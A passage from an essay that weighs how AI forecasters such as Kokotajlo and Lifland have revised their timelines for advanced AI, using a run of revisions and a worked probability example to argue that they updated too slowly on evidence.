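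It is reassuring when a forecaster revises her dates in both directions, but she may still be using the evidence poorly. If she took account of everything she knew each time, the direction of one revision would be hard to predict from the one before. Kokotajlo's published dates have moved eleven times since 2018: four times earlier, then four times later, then three times earlier. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, a sequence with so few reversals would occur only about 5% of the time. He seems to respond to new evidence gradually, over several revisions.

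That figure calls for caution because some of the eleven moves were small and the list mixes forecasts of different milestones. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020, for example, records a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, which is a different event from building AGI. Even without any error, a median can also drift a little later in each uneventful month and jump earlier when something dramatic happens. In 2025, though, his median moved later by much more than the time that had passed.

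In November 2026, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about forecasters in general, though without the arithmetic. He wrote that many of the sudden revisions felt like people "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, so he asked what anyone had expected METR to find at Anthropic. Suppose a reader would put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60% if METR confirmed the companies' accounts, and at 20% if it didn't. If she thought confirmation was 70% likely, then by the check on revisions her estimate should already have been 48%, and a confirming report should have raised it by only 12 points.

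Lifland and colleagues can answer that they were surprised, because their model had put the probability of such a fast pace below 4%. In that case they were right to make a large revision, and their mistake was setting the probability so low. But they had seen some of the evidence Mowshowitz means. In August they reported surveys in which Anthropic's staff said that the speedup AI gave their coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo used a figure of 2, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and a METR study had found much smaller ones, though METR thought that study's numbers were too low. The discount was reasonable in August but turned out to be too large.

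Mowshowitz also wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. He is largely right for someone making plans, because a company or government has to act on its best current estimate, no matter who was late in reaching it. He sensibly recommends plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. But most readers can't examine METR's data for themselves, so they must decide whose current estimate to use, and the record of past failures is one of the few things they can check. Mowshowitz himself judges forecasters by their record when he complains about late revisions.

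These revisions by AI forecasters concern only when a system will arrive, so the forecasters could consistently keep their view of the danger. The Witnesses could make the same argument for keeping their view of the Bible after 1914. The difference is that Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive before April 2030, and if companies build one, people will be able to watch how it behaves.
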